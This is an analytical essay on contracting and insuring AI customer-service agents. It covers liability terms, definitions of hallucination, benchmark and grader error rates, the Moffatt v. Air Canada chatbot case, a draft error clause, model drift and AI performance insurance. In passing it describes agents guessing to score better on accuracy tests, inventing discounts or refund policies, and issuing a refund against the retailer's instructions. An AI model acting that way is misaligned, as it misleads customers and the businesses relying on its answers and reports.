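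The customer also controls much of what determines the agent's answers. The retailer writes the agent's instructions and chooses the documents it searches. If an old returns page is among them, even an excellent model may state the wrong return period. A provider that guaranteed the agent's accuracy would want to inspect the documents, approve changes to them, and exclude errors caused by the documents. The parties could then dispute each of these conditions too.

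Finally, the provider must consider the size of the loss. The retailer pays 50 cents an answer, but one answer can trigger a refund of $200, or 400 times the price. A 1% error rate could cost $20,000 a month, so a provider that accepted this liability would need to charge about $25,000 instead of $5,000, before any allowance for bad luck. The retailer could also double the loss by raising the agent's refund limit to $400. Unless the provider priced each customer separately, careful customers would pay for the losses of careless ones. Under Anthropic's terms, the parties agree that the limits on liability are an "essential basis of the bargain", and the price presumably reflects them.

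Vendors instead expect the customer to check the output. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, tells customers to "review and verify all Outputs". This is sensible advice for someone who uses a model to draft a few letters, but at two minutes an answer, the retailer would need 333 hours a month to review 10,000 answers, or about two full-time employees. Anthropic leaves the customer to judge where human review is appropriate. The retailer might therefore have staff approve every refund above $50, though customers would still receive some false answers.

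The vendors' arguments are persuasive against a general warranty of accuracy, but much less so against narrower promises. The provider knows when it changes a model, so it can promise to give notice, keep the old version available for a fixed period, or run an agreed set of test questions before each change. None of these promises depends on the retailer's documents or exposes the provider to the cost of every refund. Providers also accept some open-ended risks. OpenAI, for example, places no limit on its liability under some of its indemnities. A few companies go further and sell performance guarantees tied to a measured score.

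### Buyers with the power to write their own terms

Governments buy enough software that they can ask suppliers for stronger commitments. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms that a public body can attach to its contract with a supplier. There is one version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version follows the Act closely. It requires the supplier to ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the parties can record in an annex.

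The word "appropriate" does not set a measurable standard. The annex can set one, but only if the buyer fills it in precisely. An arbitrator could check "In a random sample of 500 answers a month, at least 98% state the return period on the returns page of that date", but not "high accuracy". The clauses also require the system to keep automatic logs, and a missing log is easy to prove. But they leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A city that measured 96% against a promised 98% would have proved a breach, but would still need a clause in the main contract to determine what the supplier owed.

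American federal buyers have won some specific changes to standard terms. In terms published by the government reseller Carahsoft, Google warrants for only 60 days that its services or software will perform substantially in accordance with the accompanying written materials. For a language model, this promise would have the same weakness as any other warranty of conformity. A 2024 version of OpenAI's agreement for federal buyers has a more useful term, under which later material changes to OpenAI's policies do not bind the agency unless it agrees to them, which it can do simply by using a new service. Under the May 2025 commercial agreement, by contrast, a business that ordered through an automated web page generally accepts updates by continuing to use the service. Anyone can verify the federal term by comparing two dated documents, but it covers the rules for using the model, not the quality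 of its answers.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to include two principles for the model's answers, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in new contracts for language models. Under the first, a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the model.

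The order therefore sets a real penalty but is vague about what triggers it. The EU clauses leave room for a precise trigger but leave the penalty to the buyer. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 adds some duties that are easier to check. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and guidance for users, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. But a vendor could do all of this and still supply a model that is often wrong.

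Proving a breach of the truthfulness principle itself would be much harder. Every language model gives some false answers, so read literally, the principle would put every vendor in breach from the first day. If the agency tolerates some errors, it needs an acceptable error rate and a way to test for it, and the order contains neither. The agency would also have to decide whether a model is untruthful when it accurately repeats a deadline from the agency's own outdated guidance.

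## Hallucination

An answer that accurately repeats outdated guidance is a hallucination under some research definitions but not under others. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning changed. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. Once models could answer questions without a source, many researchers began to use it for fluent but false statements about the world.

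These meanings can conflict. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model's input includes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model's answer is that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

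### Unsupported or false

If a contract defines hallucination as output that is unfaithful to a source, the parties can check for it by comparing the answer with the source. If the contract defines it as output that is false about the world, they also need an authority on the facts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the word for the first problem and calling the second "factuality". In one example, a model trained on data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 the answer is wrong, because Paris has since held the Games, but it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. In another example, a document states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, although the answer is true.

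Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be checked against it. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. A contract clause covering "intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations" would therefore leave the meaning of "extrinsic" open to dispute.

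Training data would make a particularly poor reference standard for a contract. Model providers rarely disclose all of it, so the retailer could not prove what it contains. Even Bang and colleagues, who built their test questions from Wikipedia, had to assume that most advanced models had learned from it. The mathematical framework in *Innovation* (2026) has no notion of truth separate from the training data. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This simplification is reasonable for proving theorems, but a contract that used the same definition would count the retailer's correct return period as a hallucination if the training data did not contain it.

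### Guessing and the reward for it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood and tries to explain why models produce them. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the training data was accurate.

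Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although over three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

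The retailer's SLA, with its 99% target, has the same flaw. Suppose the agent is unsure about 150 of the month's 10,000 questions and gets the rest right. If it passes those 150 to staff and the SLA does not count them as correct, it scores 98.5% and the provider owes a $500 credit. If it guesses and is right 60% of the time, it scores 99.4% and the provider owes nothing, but 60 customers get false answers.

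Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for an error in advance and instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points if *t* is 90%. The retailer can calculate its own threshold from its costs. If passing a question to staff costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $180, a correct answer saves $5 and a wrong one costs an extra $175. The penalty should therefore be 175/5, or 35 points, which makes the threshold 35/36, or about 97%. On this scale the cautious agent scores 9,850 points for the month and the guessing agent 7,840.

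Different errors warrant different penalties. The 2026 paper points out that an invented acronym does less harm than a false statement about how many people an elevator can carry. The retailer might set a higher penalty for a wrong return period than for a wrong shop address.

Kalai and colleagues analyse an abstract set of errors, which lets them "side-step these definitional tangles" over which answers count as hallucinations. That is enough for their proof, but the parties to a contract must decide which answers belong in the set.

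### Four answers from the retailer's agent

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination depends on the same three choices: what to treat as true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Once these choices are made, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The parties to a contract can adapt this definition by choosing what to treat as true.

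Consider four answers that the agent might give:

1. It tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a lamp. The current limit is 30 days, but the agent is accurately repeating an old returns page that is still among its documents.
2. A customer asks whether the delivery crew will take away her old sofa. None of the documents mention this. The agent guesses that they will, and it is right.
3. A customer says that her lamp arrived 45 days ago and asks whether returns are free. The agent answers, "Yes, returns are free." This is true, but she is too late to return it. She drives to the shop for nothing.
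4. The agent offers a customer 20% off her next order. The retailer has no such discount.

| Answer | Unfaithful to the agent's documents? | False about the world? | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, with the current policy pages as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old page | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guesses correctly | Yes | No | Depends on the training data | No: the pages leave it unknown |
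| True but misleading | No | No | No | No, unless the parties count what an answer implies |
| Invents a discount | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the training data contain such an offer | Yes, if the pages list every offer; otherwise unknown |

Only the invented discount comes close to being a hallucination under all four definitions. The disagreement over the old page is probably the most important, because the agent may repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks. A provider would prefer the first definition, since the retailer left the page there, while the retailer would prefer the second. None of the definitions clearly covers the misleading answer, although the customer made a wasted trip because of it and may complain to the retailer.

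All four examples are statements, but some researchers now apply the word to actions too. Liu and colleagues cite a benchmark that counts an agent's action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of the task or what the agent can observe. Under that definition, a refund that the agent issued against the retailer's instructions could be a hallucination even if the agent told the customer nothing false.

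### What the published rates measure

A party that wants a numerical limit may look to published hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, reports the lowest rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%).

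The 4% does not mean that 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers are false. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Two invented agents show how much this matters:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate by this formula | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
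|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9,800 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 1.5% |
| Agent B | 6,000 | 160 | 3,840 | 4% | 1.6% |

Most retailers would choose Agent A, but under this formula it would fail a clause requiring "a hallucination rate below 5%", while Agent B would pass.

Vectara, an AI company that publishes a hallucination leaderboard, measures faithfulness instead. It has each model summarise a set of articles, and a second model scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. This test is closer to what the retailer's agent does, since both involve working from documents, but an answer that faithfully repeated an outdated article would still pass.

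The rate also depends on what is counted. If one false claim makes a whole answer wrong, long answers fail more often than short ones. If each answer contains five independent claims and each claim has a 99% chance of being correct, about 95% of answers will be fully correct. A contract could count claims instead of answers, or ignore errors that make no difference to the customer. Artificial Analysis does something similar in a test of legal work, where a model loses all credit for a task over a hallucination only if it is "material". A contract that used this term would need to define it.

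### Errors by the grader

Since checking every answer by hand would take too long, the parties may use another model as the grader. Suppose 2% of the agent's answers are wrong, and the grader flags 90% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

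The grader flags 474 answers, 294 of them (about 62%) wrongly, so the reported error rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Correct answers far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of false flags produces more false flags than true ones. An agent that never made a mistake would still have a reported error rate of 3% and miss the 99% target every month.

If the parties know the grader's catch rate and false-flag rate, they can correct the reported error rate by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. Here, (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) gives 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate is really 4%, the true error rate is only 0.9%, and the provider has met its target. A trial on 500 good answers could easily give 3% when the real figure is 4%, so both sides would have grounds to dispute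 the result.

The problem remains even when the grader has a high score. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on questions about Monperrus's life and found that the best models, used as judges, could identify known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of errors that a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The invented grader above would also score 0.93 on a test set in which half the answers were wrong, but it would score 0.53 on the retailer's answers, of which only 2% are wrong.

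The better solution is to use the grader as a filter and have a person check the answers it flags. At two minutes each, the 474 flagged answers would take about 16 hours. The checker would confirm 180 errors, a measured rate of 1.8%, and the parties could check a random sample of the remaining answers to estimate how many errors the grader had missed. The contract should also specify the grader's version and instructions, because changing either could change the score even if the agent stayed the same.

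### How insurers use the word

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and counted eight whose insurers publicly say they cover hallucination, including products from Armilla, Coalition and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They recorded hallucination as covered if a product page named it, whether or not they had seen the policy. They expect that a count based on the wording of actual policies would be substantially lower.

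Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, changed its policy language after hearing concerns about "the gray area of model hallucinations", according to its marketing article *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026). The policy now defines a "Security Failure" to include events specific to AI, so Coalition says a customer need not argue that a language model's failure is a wrongful act. However, the article does not quote the new definition or explain what a hallucination is. When the retailer's agent gives a customer the wrong return period, the retailer has not had a security failure in the ordinary sense, because nobody has broken into its systems.

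Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists eight scenarios and the part of the policy that would apply to each. They include an AI-written post that disparages a competitor and an outage of an AI customer service tool. None involves a false answer to a customer. The closest is a negligence claim over an AI product whose performance deteriorates, but that cover is for technology businesses. The page also warns that it is neither a contract nor a guarantee of coverage, and it differs from the 2026 article on claims that a chatbot wrongly shared data. The article says such a claim is covered, citing the policy's network security and privacy cover, while the scenario page refers customers to a separate endorsement, typically with a lower limit.

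AIUC offers audits, insurance and a certification standard for AI agents. Goldman (2025) reports in the Fortune article *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC's auditors try to make an agent hallucinate or fail in other ways. Goldman writes that the insurance "could cover the fallout" if an assistant in finance invents a policy or misquotes tax information. These examples resemble the retailer's losses more closely than Coalition's do, but they are a journalist's description. They do not establish, for instance, whether the false statement must cause a claim by an outsider, or whether the insurer would pay for an accurate quotation from an old page.

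Neither company's published material defines hallucination. A buyer should ask for the policy and check whether the word appears there, because a policy can cover the consequences of a false answer without using the word.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case about a chatbot's false answer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not depend on the word "hallucination" either. It is a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

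Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a return flight for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for a refund of the difference on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

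The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

The duty arose because Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not rely on the correct page either, because it did not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, and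 Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it had not supplied a copy of them.

Rivers awarded damages, which is slightly different from enforcing the chatbot's promise. He compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, taxes included, and arrived at $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, the total was $812.02. (Two small slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The fares add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23.)

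The word "hallucination" does not appear in the decision, and Rivers could not have applied most of the research definitions because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A language model may have invented the 90 days, or the chatbot may have repeated an old script, which would make its answer faithful to its source. The difference did not matter under the law of misrepresentation. Moffatt needed only a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had said, but a claimant who had to prove why it said so would need records such as the instructions, the documents retrieved and the version of the model, which *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping.

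The decision has limited authority. In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada argued its case badly, and a better prepared company might have produced its terms or shown how it tested the chatbot. But the legal test is older than chatbots, and it works rather well for the retailer's four answers. It could cover the old page, the invented discount and even the misleading answer, provided that the retailer was careless and the customer lost money by relying on the answer. The correct guess would cause no loss, so there would be no claim.

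To cover customers' claims, an insurer could therefore insure the retailer's legal liability for false or misleading statements, without mentioning hallucination. That policy would not cover the $180 refund on the lamp, because that customer has no complaint. To recover such losses from the provider or an insurer, the retailer needs a contract that defines the error.

### A draft clause

The following draft for the retailer's contract with the provider uses the choices that Liu and colleagues identify, but avoids the word "hallucination":

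> An Answer Error is a statement by the agent to a customer that (a) contradicts the Policy File as it stood at the time, or (b) promises a payment, discount or service that the Policy File does not list. The Policy File consists of the dated documents in Annex A. If two conflict, the newer one prevails. Words such as "probably" do not excuse an error. If the agent declines to answer or passes the question to staff, it makes no Answer Error. The provider is not responsible for an Answer Error that repeats a document the retailer supplied to the agent.

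The 60-day answer contradicts the current returns page, so it is an Answer Error under (a). Under the final paragraph, the retailer bears the loss because it supplied the old page. An insurance policy would probably omit that paragraph, since the retailer buys insurance partly against its own mistakes. The invented discount is an Answer Error under (b), and the provider is responsible for it. In both cases the parties need only the chat log and the dated documents.

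The correct guess about the sofa is also an error under (b), because the Policy File does not list the service. This rule discourages guessing and costs the provider little when there is no loss, though it seems harsh to count a true answer as an error. The parties might still exclude such answers from the monthly score.

The draft does not cover the misleading answer about free returns. A ban on "misleading" answers would again require proof of what the customer understood. A narrower addition would be "(c) omits a condition in the Policy File that, on the facts the customer has given in the chat, she does not meet". The customer had written that the lamp arrived 45 days earlier, so anyone reading the log can tell that the agent should have mentioned the 30-day limit. If she had not given the date, the answer would not count as an error under (c). The clause would miss some misleading answers,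 but a broader version would push the agent to recite every condition to every customer.

The clause works less well when the Policy File is incomplete. Suppose the retailer promises 60 days in a holiday email and forgets to add it to Annex A. A customer mentions the email, and the agent agrees that she has 60 days. Under (a) the provider is responsible for an error, even though the retailer made the promise. The provider could ask for an exception for any promise the retailer has made to customers elsewhere. That would be fairer, but the parties would then have to search the retailer's emails, advertisements and shop signs to decide whether the agent was wrong.

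## Model drift and falling performance

A contract can pay when the agent's accuracy falls over time, without judging each answer separately. Engineers and insurers usually call this fall drift, but they disagree about which declines count. Insurance Journal, reporting on a new AI liability policy, explained model drift as "performance degradation over time", which includes a decline from any cause. Leung and colleagues define it as real-world data diverging from the training data while performance "silently decays". Under their definition, a fall in accuracy that began when the provider installed a worse model would not be drift. Wallens (2025), in *AI hallucinations cover launched in first wave of new insurance products*, gives six possible causes, including changes in real-world data, models that rely too much on patterns in their own output, and the unintended consequences of updates.

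### Four changes that can lower accuracy

The retailer's agent could get worse because customers ask different questions, the correct answers change, the provider changes the model, or the retailer changes its own instructions and documents.

Let x be a customer's question and y the correct answer. Statisticians write a change in how often each question comes up as a change in P(x), and a change in which answer is correct for a given question as a change in P(y|x).

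If the retailer starts selling flat-pack wardrobes, more customers will ask about missing screws and fewer about lamps. This changes P(x) but not the correct answer to each question. It is called covariate shift, and it lowers accuracy if the agent is worse at questions about assembly. If the retailer instead cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, P(y|x) changes. A customer who asks whether she can return a lamp after 45 days should hear "yes" in February and "no" in March, so an unchanged agent that still says "yes" in March is wrong.

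*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(y|x), as do the slides in *Insuring AI* (2023) by Prosiegel, an underwriter at the reinsurer Munich Re. But *CaDrift* (2026) also applies the term to covariate shift, which it treats as "virtual" concept drift. A policy that covered "concept drift" without defining it might or might not cover the wardrobe questions.

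The notation has another problem when an agent searches documents. If x includes the returns page the agent reads with the question, the new 30-day limit changes the input, but the correct answer for any given question and version of the page stays the same. A contract should therefore describe the changes in ordinary words.

The provider's changes are often the hardest for a customer to see. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* cites research that found GPT-4's performance declined significantly over time, and notes that businesses further down the chain often cannot tell when or how the provider updates a model. The retailer's own changes can do as much damage. For example, if the retailer tells the agent to keep its answers short, the agent might leave out the conditions on free returns.

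| Change | Who controls it | Who might bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask different questions | Mostly the customers, though the retailer decides what to sell | The retailer or an insurer |
| The correct answers change | The retailer for its own policies; outsiders for consumer law or a courier's timetable | The retailer for its own policies; an insurer for outside changes |
| The provider changes the model | The provider | The provider |
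| The retailer changes its instructions or documents | The retailer | The retailer |

The last column is based on the assumption that a party should usually bear the risk of changes it controls, because it can test them first. An insurer is better placed to cover changes that neither party controls, and would be wary of paying for a decline that its customer can cause at will. In practice, a decline often has more than one cause. For example, the provider may update the model in the same week that the wardrobes go on sale.

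### An insured performance guarantee

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, under products now called aiSure. In the most common arrangement, a company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and the insurer reimburses the seller if the seller has to pay. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) describes such an arrangement for Fraugster, a Berlin company whose software detects card fraud. If the rate of chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses, was higher than expected, Fraugster would compensate its clients and an insurer in the Munich Re group would reimburse Fraugster.

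Suppose the retailer's provider offers only a monthly credit for missing its 99% target, but agrees to a separate, insured guarantee that 95% of answers will be correct. The parties would first need a metric for a single task. Munich Re insists on this for generative AI because a model can do very well at one task and fail at another. In some businesses the metric is obvious. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports examples from Mosaic, an insurer that sells cover based on aiSure: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud tool that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The sale price and the fraud eventually become known, which gives the parties an independent check on the model. The retailer's answers have no such check, so somebody has to mark them, using a definition such as "Answer Error" in the draft clause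 above.

Michael Berger, who leads Munich Re's AI insurance team, explained in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* that the company then sets the threshold by estimating the metric's probability distribution, meaning how much it is likely to vary. If the agent's accuracy has ranged from 95.5% to 97.5%, it should rarely miss a threshold of 95%, while a guarantee of 97% would pay out often and cost a great deal. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation". The retailer still bears the cost of the expected errors, which are 500 wrong answers a month at 95%.

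The test data should cover the whole range of questions the agent will receive, or at least a representative sample. Munich Re also asks developers to define that range clearly, for instance by restricting the topics. According to Emerj, Munich Re cannot guarantee a model used outside the agreed specifications. A retailer that started using its support agent for product safety advice would probably lose the guarantee for those answers.

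Munich Re's published examples don't specify the measurement period, which can determine whether anyone is paid. Suppose a fault cuts the agent's accuracy from 95% to 65% for three days before the provider fixes it. Accuracy for that 30-day month is 92%. If accuracy was 95% in the other two months of the quarter, the quarterly figure is 94%, and the fault would barely change the annual figure. Some metrics need a long measurement period. Munich Re's *Case Study* of MKIII, a lending company, describes insurance for a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and a borrower may default years after the model approves the loan.

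Finally, the parties agree on the payment. One percentage point of the retailer's 30,000 quarterly answers is 300 answers. If a wrong answer costs $20 on average, the provider might promise to pay $6,000 for every point below 95%. A score of 92% would then lead to a payment of $18,000, which the insurer would reimburse. Berger told Emerj that Munich Re ties the payout to the size of the shortfall, partly to discourage customers from exaggerating a failure.

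It is less clear whether a missed threshold is enough to trigger payment. Munich Re writes that it will pay for generative AI if damage occurs and the metric also shows underperformance. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes the Mosaic product as having "parametric-style automatic triggers", which suggests that a missed threshold alone triggers payment. These descriptions may be compatible, because the provider's damage is the $18,000 it owes the retailer. The retailer could then receive the money even if the extra wrong answers had cost it very little.

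### Armilla's two products

Armilla, a Toronto company that arranges AI insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's and elsewhere, sells a warranty and a liability policy. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, the warranty compensates an AI seller's customers if the system misses agreed metrics. The liability policy covers legal costs and damages when a third party makes a claim.

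In April 2025, Armilla launched a liability policy triggered by "underperformance", such as an AI system's failure to perform as intended (Armilla, 2025). In the best-known example, from the Financial Times article *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (reprinted by Armilla, 2025), the policy could pay if a chatbot initially gave correct information 95% of the time but later only 85%. A single mistake would not trigger a payment.

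The retailer would therefore have to show both underperformance and a third-party claim. The policy would pay nothing if accuracy fell to 85%, adding 1,000 wrong answers a month, but the only result was refunds that customers were happy to keep. It would also pay nothing if a customer sued over a wrong answer while accuracy remained at 95%. One extra error among 10,000 answers lowers accuracy only from 95% to 94.99%, even if that error leads to a $200,000 claim.

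Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss in the *Moffatt* case if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. To claim, Air Canada would have needed records of the chatbot's accuracy, which the tribunal never considered. If the chatbot had given the same wrong answer about bereavement fares since its launch, there might have been no decline to insure. (A single error can trigger a guarantee set at 100%. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a promise to catch every fraudulent transaction, where one missed fraud leads to a payout.)

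Armilla's newer descriptions state the double trigger less clearly. Armilla (2026) describes "AI Model Error Liability" as "third-party financial loss resulting from hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". Because of the word "or", a hallucination that costs a customer money appears to be enough for cover, even without a decline in accuracy. But Armilla's undated *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* describes errors and hallucinations as examples of "AI model underperformance", which seems to make a decline necessary again.

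Armilla's product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, gives a third description, which doesn't use the word "drift". It describes cover for losses from "AI errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations". In one scenario, much like the retailer's, a shop's chatbot starts quoting a refund policy the shop doesn't offer. Customers bring a class action, and the insurance pays the settlement and agreed defence costs above the deductible. That scenario involves no accuracy score, but another involves a purchasing agent that falls below a "Model Metric" listed in its insurance policy. Armilla adds that coverage depends on the wording of the issued policy.

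The retailer should ask whether every claim requires underperformance and, if so, what number the agent's performance must fall below. Without a number, the parties could argue about whether a single mistake counts as underperformance when everyone expects the agent to make some. Shortly before the launch, Armilla's *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025) warned that a model "may perform as intended and still experience performance failures".

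The retailer may still prefer this uncertainty to its existing cover. A broker at Lockton told the Financial Times that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Armilla offers up to $5 million per model and $25 million in total.

The warranty has clearer terms but covers much less. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets the limit at the annual cost of the model, which is $60,000 for the retailer. The premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription, or $1,800 to $3,000 a year. An assessment of the model costs another $10,000 to $20,000, though several buyers of the same model can share one. The buyer must notify the seller and allow time for a repair before claiming.

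The exclusions remove much of what people call drift from the warranty. The warranty does not apply if the seller modifies the model in a way that changes its performance. It also excludes data that are "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" compared with the test data, a description that might fit an old returns page among the agent's documents. Armilla warrants only the effectiveness and accuracy of its own assessment. A buyer could probably recover if the agent never performed as well as the assessment found, but would have more trouble if it performed well at first and then got worse.

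### How many answers prove a shortfall

Suppose the provider guarantees 95%, and a checker finds that 184 of 200 randomly chosen answers are correct, or 92%. The agent's true accuracy may be higher or lower than this. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of answers checked. Here the interval is 92% plus or minus 3.8 points, or about 88% to 96%. It includes 95%, so by this test the retailer has not proved a shortfall. If the checker finds the same 92% in a sample of 2,000, the interval is about 91% to 93% and the shortfall is clear. At two minutes an answer, the larger sample takes 67 hours to check and the smaller one takes less than seven.

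A retailer with only 200 answers could still argue that a shortfall is more likely than not, but its evidence would be rather weak if it had waited for its worst month before complaining. An agent that is right 95% of the time will score 92% or lower by chance in about 4% of tests of 200 answers, and the probability of this happening at least once in a year of monthly tests is about 42%.

The parties can avoid this dispute by choosing a payment rule in advance. The table compares a rule that pays whenever the score is below 95% with one that pays only when the whole confidence interval is below 95%.

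| Rule | Answers checked | How often it pays if true accuracy is 95% | How often it pays if true accuracy is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 95% | 200 | 42% | 93% |
| Score below 95% | 2,000 | 47% | Almost always |
| Whole interval below 95% | 200 | 1% | 34% |
| Whole interval below 95% | 2,000 | 2% | Almost always |

With a sample of 200 answers, the simple rule often makes a provider pay when it has kept its promise. With the same sample, the stricter rule lets a provider that is three points short avoid paying about two times in three. The stricter rule is fair to both sides with 2,000 answers, but an insurer that offers it with 200 is selling much less protection than the 95% figure suggests.

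A policy that pays for a decline has another source of error, because the baseline is also a measurement. If the parties measure 95% on 200 answers at the start and 92% on another 200 later, the fall is 3 points, plus or minus 4.8, so there may have been no fall. The ten-point fall in Armilla's example is much easier to prove, since the margin of error with 200 answers each time is plus or minus 5.8 points. A larger sample helps only if the checker draws it at random from the whole period, and it won't correct a grader's mistakes.

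### Testing the baseline

Each party stands to gain from the choice of test questions. A provider that has to stay above 95% wants easy ones. A business insured against a decline benefits from an easy first test, which sets a high baseline, and harder tests later. Armilla assesses the model before issuing a warranty, and Munich Re says it will develop the tests for generative AI jointly with the model's provider. Without an insurer, the retailer and its provider could draw 2,000 questions at random from the previous quarter's logs and pay someone independent to mark the answers.

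They could then repeat those 2,000 questions every quarter or draw a new sample each time. Repeating them shows whether a new model or new instructions have made the agent worse, if the questions stay secret from anyone who could tune the agent to them. But the old questions will not cover wardrobes, and if nobody updates the answer key when the return period changes, the test will mark the correct answer wrong. A new sample reflects all four kinds of change, but they could not tell from the result which kind was responsible.

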